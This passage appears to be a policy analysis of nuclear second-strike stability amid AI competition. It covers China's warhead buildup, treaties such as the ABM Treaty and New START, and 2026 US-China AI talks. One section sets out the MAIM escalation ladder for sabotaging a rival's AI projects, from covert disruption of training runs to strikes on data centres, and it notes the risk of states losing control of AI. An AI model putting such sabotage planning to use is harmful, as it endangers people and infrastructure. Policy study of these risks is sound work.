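A shared catastrophe deters up to a point. Suppose L1 is 10 and L2 is 100, and any nuclear war adds a loss of 100 for everyone. The ratio rises from 0.1 to 110/200, or 0.55. But if a leader is sure that war is coming, the extra 100 is lost whichever choice the leader makes, so it cancels out. A doomsday device therefore deters least when leaders already expect war, which is when a state would need it most. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a model of the race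 to AGI. When each player assumes that its rival is already racing, making the shared disaster larger does not slow anyone down.

### Why China is building more

China is the best current case of a nuclear power changing its forces. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Trump said in November 2026 that "They'll catch us within 10 years," according to the Associated Press. To grow from 620 warheads to 1,000 in four years, China would have to add about 95 a year. At that pace it would match the American stockpile of 3,700 in about 32 years. To match it within 10 years, as Trump forecast, China would have to add warheads more than three times as fast.

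American weapons gave China a good reason to want a larger nuclear force. In 2007 Tom Sauer counted only 30 Chinese warheads that could reach another continent. If a strike had destroyed 90 per cent of them, three would have been left, and today's American interceptors can engage 11. If Beijing wants 20 warheads to arrive after a strike destroys 95 per cent of its force and interceptors stop another 11, it needs 31 / 0.05, or 620 warheads, the size of its present stockpile. Against a strike that destroys 97 per cent it needs about 1,030, and against 99 per cent, 3,100. Fear of a disarming strike can justify almost any total, so the size of the arsenal is little evidence of the motive for building it.

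The composition of China's arsenal is more informative. The new silos fit a fear of a strike on China's nuclear forces, because the United States would have to use up warheads to destroy them. China's early-warning satellites and fast launch drills fit that fear too. But Kristensen and colleagues have found little sign that the silos are full, and a government expecting a disarming strike soon would presumably have mounted its warheads on missiles. About 100 warheads are for the DF-26, a missile that cannot reach the continental United States and would be more useful in a war over Taiwan.

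The timing doesn't fit neatly either, since Washington left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 but China's silo fields appeared only from 2020. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, emphasises political motives, arguing that Xi Jinping sees a larger arsenal as a way to make Washington accept China's rise. Gottemoeller wrote in 2021 that China's forces were clearly moving away from a purely retaliatory posture.

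American counterforce and missile defence probably explain why China expanded beyond a few dozen long-range warheads, and perhaps why it chose to build so many silos. They explain less well why the buildup has been so fast since 2020 and why it includes shorter-range weapons. China began building the silos five years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, so Golden Dome can't have caused their construction, though it gives Beijing a reason to fill them with missiles.

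### Sabotaging the rival's AI

A lagging state could also attack its rival's lead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers can already do this to each other, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Fear for the second strike is part of their argument, along with other dangers such as a state losing control of its AI. They list transparent oceans, exposed mobile launchers and effective missile defence among the breakthroughs that might drive a rival to act early.

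"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses that begins with spying on AI developers and covertly sabotaging training runs. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, then missile strikes on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, a state probably couldn't protect itself by burying its data centres, because underground ones would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones.

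Sabotage has to come early to work because, as Pimpale points out, once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained the AIs that matter. But early on, rivals have the least evidence of what a project will produce. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states may miss a real advance or mistake ordinary work for a threat. Suppose one project in 20 would lead to a disarming capability, and intelligence agencies flag 80 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so most sabotage would hit harmless projects.

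MAIM's stability is uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and that states could improve both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

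MAIM also resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas under MAIM it would attack first, based on its guess about where a research project was heading. A missile strike on an American data centre would start a war with a nuclear power just when the attacker doubted its own deterrent.

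The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined MAIM and its policy implications. Mazarr and Mueller have since written about alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War for its idea of making the AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict.

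For a lagging nuclear power, the equivalent would be a retaliatory force that could survive whatever its rival's AI produced. A government confident that it had such a force would have much less reason to bomb data centres. The leading state therefore has some interest in its rival keeping a second strike.

### Treaties that protected retaliation

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was the clearest case of two rivals protecting each other's ability to retaliate. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, later cut to one site. Defence and offence remained closely linked. In 1986 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, but the talks broke down over Reagan's missile-defence programme, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear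 pledge*.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, citing the threat of missiles from states such as North Korea. The next day, Russia withdrew from START II, which had never taken effect but would have eliminated land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia has therefore kept vulnerable missiles such as the SS-18.

Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) sets out the terms of New START, which Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed in 2010. Each side could deploy 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. The treaty expired in February 2026. (Today's deployed totals are well above 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.)

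The cap protected silos by limiting the number of warheads an attacker had ready. Aiming three warheads at each of Russia's 126 silos and China's 320 would take 1,338, nearly all of the 1,370 the United States now deploys on missiles. The United States has 2,695 warheads for those missiles in its stockpile, and without a cap it could in principle load most of the rest over the next few years. It would then have enough to target every silo this way twice.

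*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that no dialogue was under way when the six months ended in August. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

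### Why a leading state would sign

Gottemoeller proposes three kinds of agreement. States could declare second-strike forces a sanctuary that nobody would target. They could exchange information, set up secure communication between leaders, and help each other protect those forces. And they could limit some weapons and technologies, checking for cheating with the same sensors that threaten launchers. She expects the five long-established nuclear powers to lose their concealment at about the same time, in 20 or 25 years, which would give them a shared reason to negotiate. That shared reason would disappear if one state had a large AI lead.

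Pimpale objects that a leading state gains nothing from a treaty that helps only the laggard, and that arms control has worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. The ABM Treaty fits his argument, because Washington left once it was far richer than Moscow. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits less well. The United States had the more threatening weapons, including the Pershing IIs that Moscow feared, but gave them up because the Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles in return for about 850 American ones.

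A leading state might also sign an agreement for its own safety. Even if it never intends to strike, a rival that fears it will may adopt a launch-on-warning posture. If that posture carried a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be about 10 per cent. A state that expected its lead to last only months might prefer to settle the rules while it was ahead. However, a government might be reluctant to give up the leverage of a disarming capability for a lower risk of accidents.

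The state that is behind may also refuse limits. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". A freeze would keep China behind, though equal caps would leave it room to grow.

Submarine sanctuaries would be especially hard to agree on. A state would promise to keep its attack submarines out of certain waters, but verifying this would require sensors that could track submarines there. Concentrating missile submarines in a sanctuary would also make them easier to find if the promise were broken. Ten attack submarines would need about seven years to find one missile submarine in 40 million square kilometres of ocean, but about two months in a sanctuary of 1 million. American missile submarines are safer where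 they patrol now. China would gain more from a sanctuary, but one in the South China Sea would cover busy shipping lanes and waters that several neighbours claim.

A limit on interceptors looks more practical. Nobody can inspect every piece of software that might find a submarine, but states can use satellites to count other satellites and missile sites. An attacker without missile defences that was willing to let five of China's 620 warheads land would have to destroy 99.2 per cent of them first. An interceptor limit would therefore protect the ability to retaliate even if better search software stayed secret. But the United States would have to give up much of Golden Dome, which Trump shows no sign of doing.

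### The talks in 2026

When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. In October its foreign ministry said the idea was not fair, reasonable or realistic, according to 24 Chasa's *Марко Рубио и външният министър на Китай са обсъдили тройна среща*. Russia wants any wider agreement to include British and French weapons, but Kommersant's *Три в уме* reports that Britain and France refuse for the same reason as China.

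The United States and China have made more progress on AI. Their first official talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, and that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the contacts in 2026. In September the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls these confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they restrain nothing and include no means of verification. By November officials were setting up the channel, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

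A group of American and Chinese experts whose work feeds into official talks wants the two governments to prepare for AI interfering with a nuclear command network. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Their proposals include red lines around nuclear systems and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

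A hotline could help with a real accident. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026 Washington and Beijing came close to war over an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false. A hotline would help less if one side already believed that the other could disarm it, because a government beginning a disarming strike would also call to say that its intrusion was an accident.
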